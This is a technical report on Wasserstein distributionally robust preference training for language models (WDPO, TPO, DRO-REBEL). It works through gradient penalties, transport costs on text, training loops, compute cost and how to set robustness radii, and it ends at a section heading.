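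The gap between the penalty and the exact increase can be much larger. In one example from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022), the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss is $\max(0,\theta z-\theta+1)^2$, which reaches 1 at $z=1$ and has slope $2\theta$ there. With a radius of 0.02 and $\theta=1$, the penalty is 0.040 and the exact increase is 0.037. With $\theta=50$, the penalty is 2.0 but the exact increase is only 0.19, because the loss is steep only in a narrow strip near $z=1$ and can never exceed 1. Gao and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the exact increase is at least a fixed fraction of the Lipschitz penalty, so reducing the worst-case loss still controls the Lipschitz constant.

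### Higher orders and the gradient at each record

Now suppose that the inputs are points in a continuous space, with Euclidean distance as the transport cost and a smooth loss. Let $g_i$ be the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at record $i$. Moving that record a short distance $t_i$ in the steepest direction raises its loss by about $g_it_i$. The worst case therefore solves

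$$\max_{t_i\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_i g_it_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\le\rho^p.$$

For $p=2$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $\rho G$, where

$$G=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2}$$

is the root-mean-square gradient. The best distances are $t_i=\rho g_i/G$, so records with steeper gradients move farther. For other orders above 1, the exponent 2 in $G$ becomes $q=p/(p-1)$ and the root becomes a $q$-th root.

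As $p$ goes to infinity, the constraint on the average becomes a cap of $\rho$ on how far each record can move. Every record then moves by $\rho$, and the penalty is $\rho$ times the average gradient length. Ordinary adversarial training uses this kind of constraint, perturbing each training input by up to a fixed amount.

Two records with gradient lengths 0.1 and 0.7 show the difference at a radius of 0.1, if the loss is linear over the distances involved.

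| Order | Move of the flatter record | Move of the steeper record | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| unlimited | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

One very sensitive record can determine the whole penalty at order 1, but at infinite order it counts only in proportion to its share of the data. WDPO uses the order-2 form.

### A fixed price and the squared penalty

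Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the dual multiplier in advance instead of the radius. Writing $\eta$ for the fixed price, and charging it on the squared distance, their training loss for record $i$ is

$$\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\eta\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2\big].$$

To first order, moving a distance $t$ has a net gain of $g_it-\eta t^2$. This is largest at $t=g_i/(2\eta)$, where it equals $g_i^2/(4\eta)$. The average training loss is then approximately

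$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\frac{1}{4\eta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2.$$

The order-2 penalty comes from choosing $\eta$ to minimize the sum of the budget term $\eta\rho^2$ and $G^2/(4\eta)$. The minimum is $\rho G$, reached at $\eta=G/(2\rho)$. For example, $G=0.5$ and $\rho=0.1$ give $\eta=2.5$.

The two penalties behave differently as training changes $G$. If $G$ falls to 0.25, the order-2 penalty halves, from 0.05 to 0.025, and the radius stays at 0.1. With $\eta$ fixed at 2.5, the squared penalty falls to a quarter, from 0.025 to about 0.006, and the radius that the moves reach, $G/(2\eta)$, falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Fixing $\eta$ therefore means training against a smaller ball as the model becomes less sensitive.

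The accuracy of the squared penalty depends on how curved the loss is. If the gradient changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance and $2\eta>C$, the exact gain lies between $g_i^2/(4\eta+2C)$ and $g_i^2/(4\eta-2C)$. For $g_i=0.5$, $\eta=2.5$ and $C=1$, the exact gain is between 0.021 and 0.031, and the approximation is 0.025. When $\eta$ is too small to meet this condition, the objective being maximized may have several local peaks. Sinha and colleagues point out that finding the worst input is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero.

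They therefore recommend smooth activations and run the search itself, using 15 steps of gradient ascent per update in their experiments. Training takes five to ten times as long as usual. On handwritten digits, the condition for an easy search held for 98% of the training images. The trained network also had smaller input gradients near the test images, which is what a gradient penalty aims for directly. Their method matched or beat the alternatives against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, where the low transport penalty no longer guarantees an easy search.

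Unlike the penalty formula, a completed search also gives an exact result. If the altered records have an average squared distance of $r$ from the originals, the worst-case loss over the ball with budget $r$ equals the average training loss above plus $\eta r$. So a developer can fix $\eta$, run the search and find the size of the ball afterward.

Jian and Yang also fix the multiplier for prompt changes in the objective for which they prove convergence. The prompt radius then appears only as a constant added to each group's loss, so it can affect which group gets more weight but not how far the prompts move. Larger prompt changes under this objective require a lower multiplier.

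### The gradient of the DPO loss

The DPO loss depends on the input only through the margin, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z\ell=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_z m,\qquad \lVert\nabla_z\ell\rVert=\sigma(-m)\,\lVert\nabla_z m\rVert.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label, so the penalty is concentrated on records where the model disagrees with the label. The factor is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.88 at −2. If the margin is equally sensitive for both records, a record at −2 has a gradient norm about seven times as large as a record at 2, and contributes about 55 times as much to the mean square in $G$.

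Training can reduce this penalty by making the margin less sensitive to the input, as intended, or by raising the margin, which makes $\sigma(-m)$ smaller without making the margin more stable. A gradient penalty can therefore encourage larger margins, whereas TPO's label-flip budget lowers large margins.

At the start of training, the margin is zero for every input. If the perturbation applies to both the trained and the reference model, the gradient is also zero, and the penalty becomes nonzero only as the two models begin to differ.

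Sahu and Wells also replace their Wasserstein ball with a gradient penalty, but the gradient of their squared loss is scaled by twice the prediction error. It is therefore zero when the model matches the reward difference exactly, no matter how much a change in the text would affect the match. In DPO, the corresponding factor approaches zero only on records where the model confidently favors the chosen response.

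### The log-linear case

The order-1 penalty has a simple form for log-linear models, the class for which Xu and colleagues prove their error bound. These models set $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, where $\psi$ is a fixed vector of features of length at most 1. The normalizing constant cancels from the margin. If the reference model belongs to the same class, then

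$$m=w^\top v,\qquad w=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}),\qquad v=\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2),$$

with the preferred response first. Let the transport cost be the Euclidean distance between the vectors $v$, and keep the labels fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ has length $\sigma(-m)\lVert w\rVert$, which is always less than $\lVert w\rVert$. The order-1 penalty is therefore at most

$$\rho\lVert w\rVert=\rho\beta\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert.$$

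In this case, Wasserstein robustness amounts to a penalty on the distance from the reference parameters. The penalty would be exact if the features could take any value. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017), an earlier version of the 2022 paper, proves this for logistic loss with fixed labels. The worst case moves a very small share of the records very far, to points where the model is confidently wrong and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1.

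Real features are bounded, so the penalty is too large. Since $v$ has length at most 2, the margin is at least $-2\lVert w\rVert$. The factor is therefore at most 0.88 at $\lVert w\rVert=1$ and at most 0.55 at $\lVert w\rVert=0.1$, where the penalty is nearly twice as large as it should be.

The excess matters early in training. Let $\bar v$ be the average of $v$ over the training records. As $w$ moves away from the reference model, where $w=0$, the average loss can fall by at most $\tfrac12\lVert\bar v\rVert$ per unit of $\lVert w\rVert$, while the penalty rises by $\rho$. Both terms are convex, so if $\rho\ge\tfrac12\lVert\bar v\rVert$, the best robust model is the reference. With $\lVert\bar v\rVert=0.2$, the penalty prevents all learning at any radius of 0.1 or more. Near $w=0$ the factor is about one half everywhere, so the exact ball prevents all learning only at a radius of 0.2 or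 more, provided that the bounded features leave room to move every record that far.

The local gradient penalty behaves differently from the order-1 bound when the model is confident. The table shows one record where $v$ has length 1 and points in the same direction as $w$, so the margin equals $\lVert w\rVert$.

| Margin | Factor $\sigma(-m)$ | Gradient of the loss at the record | Order-1 bound $\lVert w\rVert$ |
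|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 6 |

The order-1 bound keeps rising as the margin grows, so penalizing it discourages larger margins. The gradient at the record peaks near a margin of 1.3 and then shrinks. Beyond that point, penalizing the gradient encourages the model to become more confident, even though the margin also becomes more sensitive to the features.

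### Adding label flips

The formula breaks down when labels can change, as Gao and colleagues remark in the 2017 version, but the problem remains convex. Earlier, the logistic-regression formula of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed how a pooled budget for label flips affects frozen text. When the features can also move without bound, the worst-case loss becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\lVert w\rVert}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(m_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\;m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big\},$$

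where $\varphi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\kappa$ is the label-flip cost, as before. The only new element is the lower limit on $\lambda$. Moving the features can always raise the loss at a rate approaching $\lVert w\rVert$ per unit of transport, so any lower price would leave an unlimited gain.

Label flips therefore compete with changes to the text for the same budget. In the earlier ten-record example with $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, flipping the label on the record with margin 6 raised the average loss by 0.6. If $\lVert w\rVert=8$, using that budget to move the features instead raises it by 0.8, so the worst case changes only the text.

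A flip can matter only if $m_i>\kappa\lVert w\rVert$, meaning the record lies farther than $\kappa$ from the boundary where the model is indifferent. With features of length at most 1, no record is farther than 2 from this boundary, so a flip cost $\kappa$ of 2 or more has the same effect in this formula as an infinite one. A designer who wants protection against changed preferences has to set $\kappa$ well below 2 or give the labels their own budget.

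### How small the radius must be

Xu and colleagues justify WDPO's gradient penalty with the main theorem of the 2022 paper by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt. For the Wasserstein distance of order 2 and a radius of $\rho_0/\sqrt n$, where $\rho_0$ is a sufficiently small constant, the robust loss equals the average loss plus the gradient penalty, with an error of order $1/n$. The penalty is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so for large datasets the error is small by comparison. The theorem assumes that the data lie in a normed vector space and that the loss is piecewise smooth, with limits on how fast its gradient can grow or jump.

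The radius has to shrink because an order-2 ball limits only the average squared distance. If only one record moves, it can move by $\rho\sqrt n$. With 60,000 records and a radius of 0.05, that is a distance of about 12, far beyond the range where a gradient describes the loss. With a radius of $\rho_0/\sqrt n$, no record that moves as a whole can go farther than $\rho_0$. Gao and colleagues justify the scaling by this limit on individual moves. At infinite order, where every record has its own limit, they don't need this condition.

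A bound from the 2017 version applies at any radius. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the order-2 formula is off by at most $C\rho^2$. The bound guarantees a useful approximation only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $G/C$. Models that fit the data confidently have small gradients, so this range is narrowest for them.

Suppose that every record has a margin of 6, and that the margin falls by 2 for each unit of movement. The gradient of the loss has length 0.005, so at a radius of 0.5 the gradient penalty adds 0.0025. The actual worst case moves about 0.7% of the records by 6 units each, which reverses their margins to −6 and adds 0.042, about 17 times as much. The penalty is accurate only for radii below about 0.015. At larger radii, moving a few records far enough to make a confident model wrong about them raises the loss more than moving every record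 slightly, and the penalty misses these large movements.

### What changes on discrete text

Any two different texts are at least one edit apart, so the loss has no gradient with respect to edit distance. Gao and colleagues generalize the gradient to metric spaces as the steepest rate of change when a second point approaches the first, but they define it only for spaces without isolated points, and every point in a finite set of texts is isolated.

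The dual formula still works. Let

$$R=\max_{i,\;z\ne z_i}\frac{\ell(z)-\ell(z_i)}{d(z,z_i)^p}$$

be the largest increase in loss per unit of $d^p$, starting from any training record. If some change raises the loss, setting $\lambda=R$ shows that the worst case adds at most $R\rho^p$. For small radii it adds exactly this amount, until the budget is large enough to change one record completely. The increase is therefore proportional to $\rho^p$, while the gradient formula is proportional to $\rho$.

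Suppose the order is 2, the radius is 0.1, and the best single edit to each record raises its loss by 0.5, while no single edit anywhere raises the loss by more. The ball allows 1% of the records to change by one edit, which adds $0.01\times0.5=0.005$ to the average loss. The penalty formula, with a slope of 0.5 per edit, adds $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which is ten times too much.

| Radius | Share of records with one edit | Exact increase, order 2 | Penalty formula |
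|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error gets worse as the radius shrinks, whereas in a continuous space a smaller radius makes the formula more accurate.

The theorem's radius allows almost no changes to the texts in the dataset. At order 2, the squared distances over the whole dataset can total at most $n\rho^2$, which equals $\rho_0^2$ when the radius is $\rho_0/\sqrt n$. If $\rho_0=1$, the ball allows one edit to one record, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

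An embedding distance has the same problem if the ball is restricted to real texts, because the vectors of different tokens are at least some minimum distance apart. The gradient penalty can overestimate the effect of real edits, as in the table, or underestimate it when the loss is flat near "10" and much higher at "70". WDPO's penalty is best understood as limiting how sensitive the loss is to small movements of the embeddings, and it has no fixed relation to the worst loss over real texts.

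### The largest change from a single edit

At order 1, the Lipschitz penalty remains valid for text, and edit distance makes its constant easier to describe. If two records are $k$ edits apart, a path of $k$ single edits connects them. The loss changes by at most the largest single-edit change at each step, so the total change is at most $k$ times that amount. Dividing by the distance $k$ gives

$$L=\max_{d(z,z')=1}|\ell(z)-\ell(z')|.$$

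In the example where the best single-edit gain is 0.5, $L=0.5$. At order 1 with a radius of 0.1, the penalty and the exact increase are both 0.05, because a tenth of the records can change by one edit.

The path argument depends on the cost. If some edits have higher weights, $L$ is the largest change per unit of weight. Dividing the distance by text length breaks the argument, because the step lengths along a path no longer add up to the distance between its ends. Giving some texts an infinite cost can also break it, because every shortest path between two allowed texts may pass through a forbidden one.

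The slope of the DPO loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $L$ is at most the largest change in the margin from a single edit. An edit that makes the text improbable may barely change the margin. A misspelling that lowers the log-probability of a response by 10 under both the trained and the reference model leaves the log-ratio unchanged. If the drop is 10 under one model and 4 under the other, the log-ratio changes by 6 and, at $\beta=0.1$, the margin changes by 0.6.

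The constant still covers every possible text, including gibberish no user would write, and a single strange prompt can determine it. Sampling edits to the training records gives only a lower bound on $L$, but this bound can be a better guide to the training data, because at order 1 the exact increase depends on edits to those records and texts within reach of them. For orders above 1, the reliable alternative on text is to use the dual formula and search for the worst edits.

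## Running the training and setting the radius

The gradient-based methods measure how the loss responds to small movements of the model's input vectors, so they don't have to search over edited texts. A coefficient or step size controls how far the vectors move. The papers call one of their settings a radius, but the vectors can move much less than that during a run, and the distance changes as the model learns.

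### One WDPO update

A tokenizer turns text into integers, and a loss has no gradient with respect to an integer. Xu and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, where each integer has become a vector. One update has four steps:

1. Look up the vectors for the prompt and both responses, and run the trained and reference models to get the margin and the DPO loss.
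2. Differentiate each record's loss with respect to its vectors. Call the length of this gradient $g_i$.
3. Add $c\,g_i^2$ to that record's loss, where $c$ is the robustness coefficient.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the model's parameters and take a step.

Xu and colleagues write the coefficient as $\rho_o$ and report Llama results at 0.005 and 0.01. This report uses $c$ instead, to avoid confusing the coefficient with a radius.

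Only the vectors that the model reads can move, while the tokens that it has to predict and the label stay fixed.

The size of the penalty also depends on $\beta$. Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for a small GPT-2 model trained on emotional texts and $\beta=0.01$ for the Llama models. At the same log-ratios and a margin near zero, the lower value makes the gradient about ten times smaller and the squared penalty about a hundred times smaller, so a coefficient that works in one setting may have almost no effect in the other.

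### Which inputs move

Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the reference model also receives the altered vectors, or which tokens count toward the gradient. Both details change what the penalty measures, so anyone who reuses their coefficients should check the released code.

A real edit changes the text that both models score, so a misspelling that shifts both log-probabilities equally does not change the margin. If only the trained model scores the misspelled text, and its log-probability for the preferred response falls by 10, the margin appears to fall by 1 at $\beta=0.1$. The penalty then discourages a sensitivity that the reference model shares, and training can reduce that sensitivity only by moving the trained model away from the reference.

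The choice also affects the penalty's value at the start of training, which is zero if both inputs move and positive if only the trained model's input does.

The choice of tokens matters because DPO code usually processes the prompt twice, once with each response. Suppose moving the prompt vectors makes both responses more likely by the same amount, with an effect on the margin of +3 through the preferred response and −3 through the rejected one. Moving both copies together then does not change the margin. But if the code treats the copies as separate inputs, the squared gradient is $9+9=18$ instead of 0. The penalty then covers records in which the two responses answer slightly different prompts, which no real dataset contains.

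In TPO, Jian and Yang move only the prompt tokens, mask out padding, and use the same displacement for the preferred response, the rejected response and the reference model. In their own version of WDPO, Sahu and Wells track gradients on the trained model's input embeddings, which implies that the reference model's input stays fixed.

### Dropping the square root

In the published WDPO algorithm, the penalty is $\rho_o G$, where $G$ is the root-mean-square gradient over the data. In large training runs, each GPU handles only a few records at a time, and Xu and colleagues warn that averaging so few gradients makes the penalty noisy and unstable. They therefore drop the square root and penalize the squared gradient of each record.

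Small batches also bias the root-mean-square gradient length. For the earlier pair of records, with gradient lengths 0.1 and 0.7, it is 0.5 on one GPU. On two GPUs with one record each, the root-mean-square on each GPU is just that record's gradient length, and the two average to 0.4. This average gradient length is the penalty for a ball of infinite order, so adding GPUs would change the kind of ball the penalty corresponds to. The mean square averages to 0.25 in both cases.

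Xu and colleagues justify the replacement with the inequality $\sqrt{x}<x$, which would make the new penalty an upper bound on the old one. The inequality holds only when $x$, the mean squared gradient, is above 1. When $x$ is below 1, the new penalty is smaller than the old one. At $\beta=0.01$ and a margin of zero, $x$ exceeds 1 only if the difference in log-ratios changes by more than 200 per unit of movement.

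| Root-mean-square gradient $G$ | Penalty with the root, $0.005\,G$ | Penalty without it, $0.005\,G^2$ | Implied radius, $0.01\,G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The squared penalty has a better justification, which needs no inequality. As the previous section showed, it approximates training with a fixed dual multiplier $\eta$, where $c=1/(4\eta)$. A coefficient of 0.005 therefore corresponds to a price of 50 per unit of squared distance. At that price, the most profitable movement for a record is

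$$t_i=\frac{g_i}{2\eta}=2c\,g_i=0.01\,g_i.$$

The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square of these movements, which is the order-2 radius that the run covers. This radius equals the stated value of 0.005 only when $G=0.5$.

The radius changes during training because $G$ does. If a record's margin changes by 2 per unit of movement, its vectors move by 0.01 at a margin of 0 but by only 0.00005 at a margin of 6. Records on which the model is confident hardly move, although a real change in users or wording could overturn some of those judgments.

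A developer who wants a constant radius $\rho$ can keep the squared penalty and adjust its coefficient $c$. The gradient of $\rho G$ with respect to the parameters is $\rho/(2G)$ times the gradient of the mean squared penalty. Setting $c=\rho/(2G)$, with a running average for $G$, therefore gives the update of the original formula without computing a root on each small batch. For a radius of 0.005, $c$ is 0.005 when $G=0.5$ and rises to 0.025 when $G=0.1$. The GPUs could also share their squared gradients, one number per record, as Xu and colleagues already do with the losses in KLDPO.

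### TPO's training loop

Jian and Yang carry out an explicit search for a harmful prompt displacement. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch from every group and set the displacement $\delta$ of each prompt to zero.
2. Move $\delta$ in the direction that raises the label-robust loss minus $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. If $\delta$ becomes longer than $\sqrt{2\rho_X}$, where $\rho_X$ is the prompt radius, shorten it to that length. Repeat this $K$ times.
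3. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size, then move the weights back within the allowed distance of the training proportions.
4. Hold the displacements and weights fixed, and update the model on the weighted loss.

The group weights in step 3 change gradually. With two equal groups, losses of 0.7 and 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the first update changes the weights to 0.505 and 0.495. If the gap in losses persists and the group radius is 0.1, the harder group reaches its maximum weight of 0.6 after about 20 updates.

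In the experiments on emotional texts, Jian and Yang set $K=1$ and use a step size of 0.001 for the displacement. The quadratic penalty has zero slope at $\delta=0$, so a single step gives

$$\delta=0.001\times\text{the gradient of the loss},$$

unless the cap shortens it. This has two consequences that Jian and Yang do not discuss.

First, $\gamma$ has no influence on the displacement. It still appears in the group losses, but if all groups share the same $\gamma$ and prompt radius, the constant term $\gamma\rho_X$ cancels when the weights are normalized. For a gradient of length 2 and $\gamma=1$, the remaining term is 0.000002. The two values Jian and Yang tried, 0.1 and 1, should therefore produce almost identical runs. The run effectively uses $\gamma=1{,}000$, the value at which 0.001 times the gradient would be the best displacement for a roughly linear loss.

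Second, the prompt radius matters only for records whose gradients are long enough to reach the cap.

| Prompt radius $\rho_X$ | Longest displacement allowed | Gradient length needed to reach it in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 14 |
| 0.0005 | 0.032 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 141 |

With a gradient of length 2, one step covers 0.002, which is 1.4% of the largest cap. Jian and Yang found that accuracy improved as the prompt radius rose from very small values and quickly leveled off. This pattern would appear if the cap became too large to limit the steps, so the plateau is weak evidence that the method tolerates a large prompt radius. To make the radius matter, a developer could take many more steps or scale a single step so that it ends at the cap.

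The cap applies to all the prompt's vectors together. In the emotion experiments, each prompt is the first four tokens of a short social-media text. A total displacement of 0.141, spread evenly, moves each of four tokens by 0.07 but each token of a 400-token prompt by only 0.007. A prompt radius chosen on the short texts therefore allows a smaller average change per token in ordinary, longer chat prompts.

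### The Wasserstein update in DRO-REBEL

WDPO and TPO train on a fixed dataset. Sahu and Wells instead collect new responses throughout training. Their method, DRO-REBEL, is a robust version of an algorithm called REBEL. In each round, the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward function scores them. A frozen copy of the current model becomes the reference for that round. The loss on a record is

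$$\left(\frac1b\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\right)^2,$$

where $b$ is a scaling constant. The Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty, takes one or more steps on the sum, and then starts a new round with new responses and a new reference.

The published algorithm includes the square root, but Sahu and Wells drop it in their implementation, citing the same inequality as Xu and colleagues. Their coefficient therefore also sets a fixed penalty on distance rather than a radius.

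Resetting the reference every round makes the choice of which models' inputs to alter especially important. The trained model and the reference are identical at the start of each round, so if both receive the altered vectors, the penalty contributes nothing to the first step. With only one step per round, the robust method would be the same as ordinary REBEL. Altering only the trained model's input avoids this, but the penalty then includes sensitivity that the reference shares.

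Coefficients for REBEL and DPO also can't be compared directly, because the two losses have different scales. Sahu and Wells set $b=0.01$ for REBEL and $\beta=0.1$ for DPO in their emotion experiments. Suppose the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses changes by $D$ per unit of movement, and their rewards differ by 0.5. The REBEL loss has a gradient of length $2\times0.5\times100\,D=100D$ at the start of a round, while the DPO loss has a gradient of length $0.5\times0.1\,D=0.05D$ at a margin of zero. The same coefficient therefore implies a movement 2,000 times as long in REBEL as in DPO.

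The center of the ball also moves. Each round's nominal distribution consists of the current model's responses, so the penalty concerns small departures from that round's responses and does not limit how far the responses in round 40 can be from those in round 1.

| | WDPO | TPO | DRO-REBEL, Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | fixed | fixed | new responses each round |
| Vectors that move | at the embedding output; tokens unspecified | prompt tokens | trained model's input |
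| Reference model's input | unspecified | moves with the trained model's | fixed |
| Movement of a record | $2c$ times its gradient | 0.001 times its gradient, up to a cap | $2c$ times its gradient |
| Main extra computation | derivative of a gradient | search for a displacement | derivative of a gradient, plus generation and scoring |

### Computing cost

WDPO takes extra compute and memory because its loss contains a gradient. To update the parameters, the training code has to differentiate that gradient, which means keeping the intermediate results of the first differentiation in memory. Xu and colleagues call this double computation the method's main practical limitation. They used WDPO to train Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but for the 8-billion-parameter model they report only KLDPO, which needs no second gradient. Their Llama runs used eight H100 GPUs. Sahu and Wells,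 however, report results for both WDPO and their own Wasserstein method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so training with WDPO at that size is possible.

TPO avoids the second derivative by finding the displacement and then holding it fixed. Each search step still adds forward and backward passes through both models. Developers must also run the reference model on every altered prompt, so they cannot precompute its log-probabilities as they can for ordinary DPO. Jian and Yang timed a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two H100 GPUs.

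| Active parts of TPO | Extra time compared with DPO |
|---|---|
| Groups | 3.5 minutes |
| Groups and prompts | 13.8 minutes |
| Groups, prompts and labels | 14.9 minutes |

The prompt search accounts for 10.3 of the 14.9 minutes. The label part only adds a simple function of a margin the code has already computed, so some of its 1.1 minutes may be ordinary variation between runs.

The same approach could reduce the compute WDPO needs. A developer could compute the gradient with respect to the input vectors, move the vectors by $2c$ times that gradient, and then update the model on the DPO loss at the new position while holding the displacement fixed. To first order, this gives the same parameter update as the squared penalty without differentiating a gradient.

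In each round of online training, the model has to generate two responses per prompt and the reward function has to score them. In the emotion experiments of Sahu and Wells, this meant 64 new comparisons in each of 40 rounds. With long responses, generation can easily take longer than the updates.

### Sampling error and real shift

A radius can cover sampling error, which is the difference between the collected records and the population they came from. It can also cover a real shift, which is the difference between that population and the people who will use the model.

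Sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, and the theory behind WDPO uses a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records. If the constant is 1, the radius is 0.01 for 10,000 records and 0.001 for a million. But a real shift in preferences doesn't get smaller as the developer collects more records. If future users would reverse 3% of the verdicts and flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, the order-1 distance is 0.03 for a dataset of any size. With the constant still at 1, the radius is too small to cover this shift once the dataset has more than about 1,100 records.

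How the radius is chosen also determines which gap it covers. Jian and Yang chose the settings for their emotion experiments by average accuracy on a validation set with the same group proportions, unaltered prompts and preference rule as the training data. Such a search can find a setting that reduces overfitting, but it cannot test whether a larger radius would help under shift, because the validation data contain no shift. A developer who wants protection against a shift needs to include one example of it in the validation data and a different example in the final test.

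Jian and Yang acknowledge that they have no principled rule for choosing the radii. They found that the label radius had the most influence, with moderate values improving robustness and large ones reducing performance. They tune the radii, as Xu and colleagues tune the WDPO coefficient, rather than deriving them from a measured distance between populations.

### Measuring the distance between two preference datasets

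A more direct approach is to measure a shift that has already happened. The developer needs two preference datasets that differ in roughly the way future data might differ from the training data. They could come from annotators in two countries, or from the same service a year apart. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw the same number of records from each dataset, and write every record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response.
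2. Compute the chosen transport cost between every record in the first sample and every record in the second. Two samples of 2,000 records require 4 million costs.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost, after raising the costs to the power $p$. With samples of equal size, this matching is an optimal transport plan.
4. Average the matched costs, still raised to the power $p$, and take the $p$-th root.
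5. Repeat the calculation with two separate samples from the same dataset.

The last step is necessary because even two samples from the same population are some distance apart. Prompts rarely repeat exactly, so each record has to move to a different one. Suppose the distance is 0.86 between the two countries and 0.80 between two samples from the same country. A radius of 0.86 would mostly cover the gaps between individual records. The excess of 0.06 is a better first estimate of the shift, although the subtraction gives no guarantee. To check whether the excess could be due to chance, the developer can pool the records, repeatedly split them at random and recompute the distance each time. Larger samples reduce the same-country distance, but only slowly in a space with many dimensions.

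Recording only one verdict per comparison can inflate the measured distance between two datasets. Suppose annotators in both countries split 60 to 40 on every comparison, so the true distance is zero. With one verdict per comparison in each dataset, the verdicts still differ in $2\times0.6\times0.4=48\%$ of cases. If the texts are identical, a label flip counts as a distance of 1, and all other changes count as much more, the measured order-1 distance is 0.48. With many verdicts on each pair, the developer can compare the proportions instead, and a change from 60% to 55% support then contributes 0.05.

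The matching also shows how much prompts, responses and labels each contribute to the distance. If nearly all of it comes from labels, a label budget like TPO's is a better choice than a gradient penalty on the text. Reading some of the matched records is a useful check on the cost function. If the lowest-cost matches pair "take 10 mg" with "take 70 mg", the developer should fix the cost function before using the distance.

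### From a measured distance to a training setting

The measured distance is a valid radius only for a method that uses the same transport cost. As implemented, WDPO and TPO give no finite cost to most changes between real datasets. WDPO moves vectors at fixed positions, so it has no finite cost for turning a 50-token response into a 70-token one. Under TPO's prompt cost, two datasets with different response pairs are infinitely far apart.

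A developer therefore can't use a distance of 0.06 between sentence vectors to choose the coefficient for WDPO. To use the measured distance directly, they would have to train with the dual formula and search over candidate texts, with the same transport cost and Wasserstein order used in the measurement.

For a gradient penalty, one can set the radius by matching the change in loss instead of the distance. To measure that change, one can train an ordinary DPO model and compare its average loss on held-out data from the two populations. Suppose the loss is 0.50 on the first and 0.56 on the second, and the root-mean-square gradient $G$ is 0.5. An order-2 ball of radius $\rho$ adds about $\rho G$ to the loss, so an increase of 0.06 corresponds to $\rho=0.12$. The penalty coefficient is then $c=\rho/(2G)=0.12$, which is 24 times the 0.005 used in the WDPO experiments.

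This is only a starting point. The penalty and the real shift may raise the loss by the same amount for different reasons, for example if the second population reversed some verdicts. A movement of 0.12 may also be too large for the gradient to predict its effect. The developer can test that by moving the vectors by the calculated amount and comparing the actual increase in loss with the prediction. If the two differ by a large factor, the developer can no longer reliably interpret the coefficient as a radius.

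### Signs of a failed run

The total loss combines the fit to the labels with the penalty, so it hides most problems. Developers should record the average margin, the ordinary DPO loss, the root-mean-square gradient and the implied radius separately.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Margins stay near 0 and the DPO loss near 0.693 | The penalty or the label radius is too large, so the model stays at the reference | Halve the setting and run again |
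| The penalty falls while margins keep growing | The model is becoming more confident, not less sensitive | Track the gradient of the margin itself |
| The penalty falls while the embedding vectors grow longer | Training is rescaling the space in which the penalty measures distance | Freeze the embedding layer |
| Different prompt radii give the same result | Few displacements reach the cap | Count how many do, and take longer or more steps |
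| Results change with the number of GPUs | Each GPU computes its own square root | Share the squared gradients, or use the squared penalty |
| One group stays at its maximum weight | Its labels may be noisy or its batches too small | Inspect the labels before raising the group radius |
| The penalty falls but the loss on reworded prompts does not | Stability to small vector movements has not carried over to real text | Train on checked rewordings |

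Rounding can also erase displacements. Many training runs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a search moves coordinates of that size by 0.00002, rounding restores the original values, and the "worst-case" prompt is the same as the recorded one. Comparing the loss before and after the displacement reveals the problem. Adding the displacement in 32-bit precision fixes it, provided the model also reads the result in that precision.

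## Testing whether the trained model is robust to the intended shift

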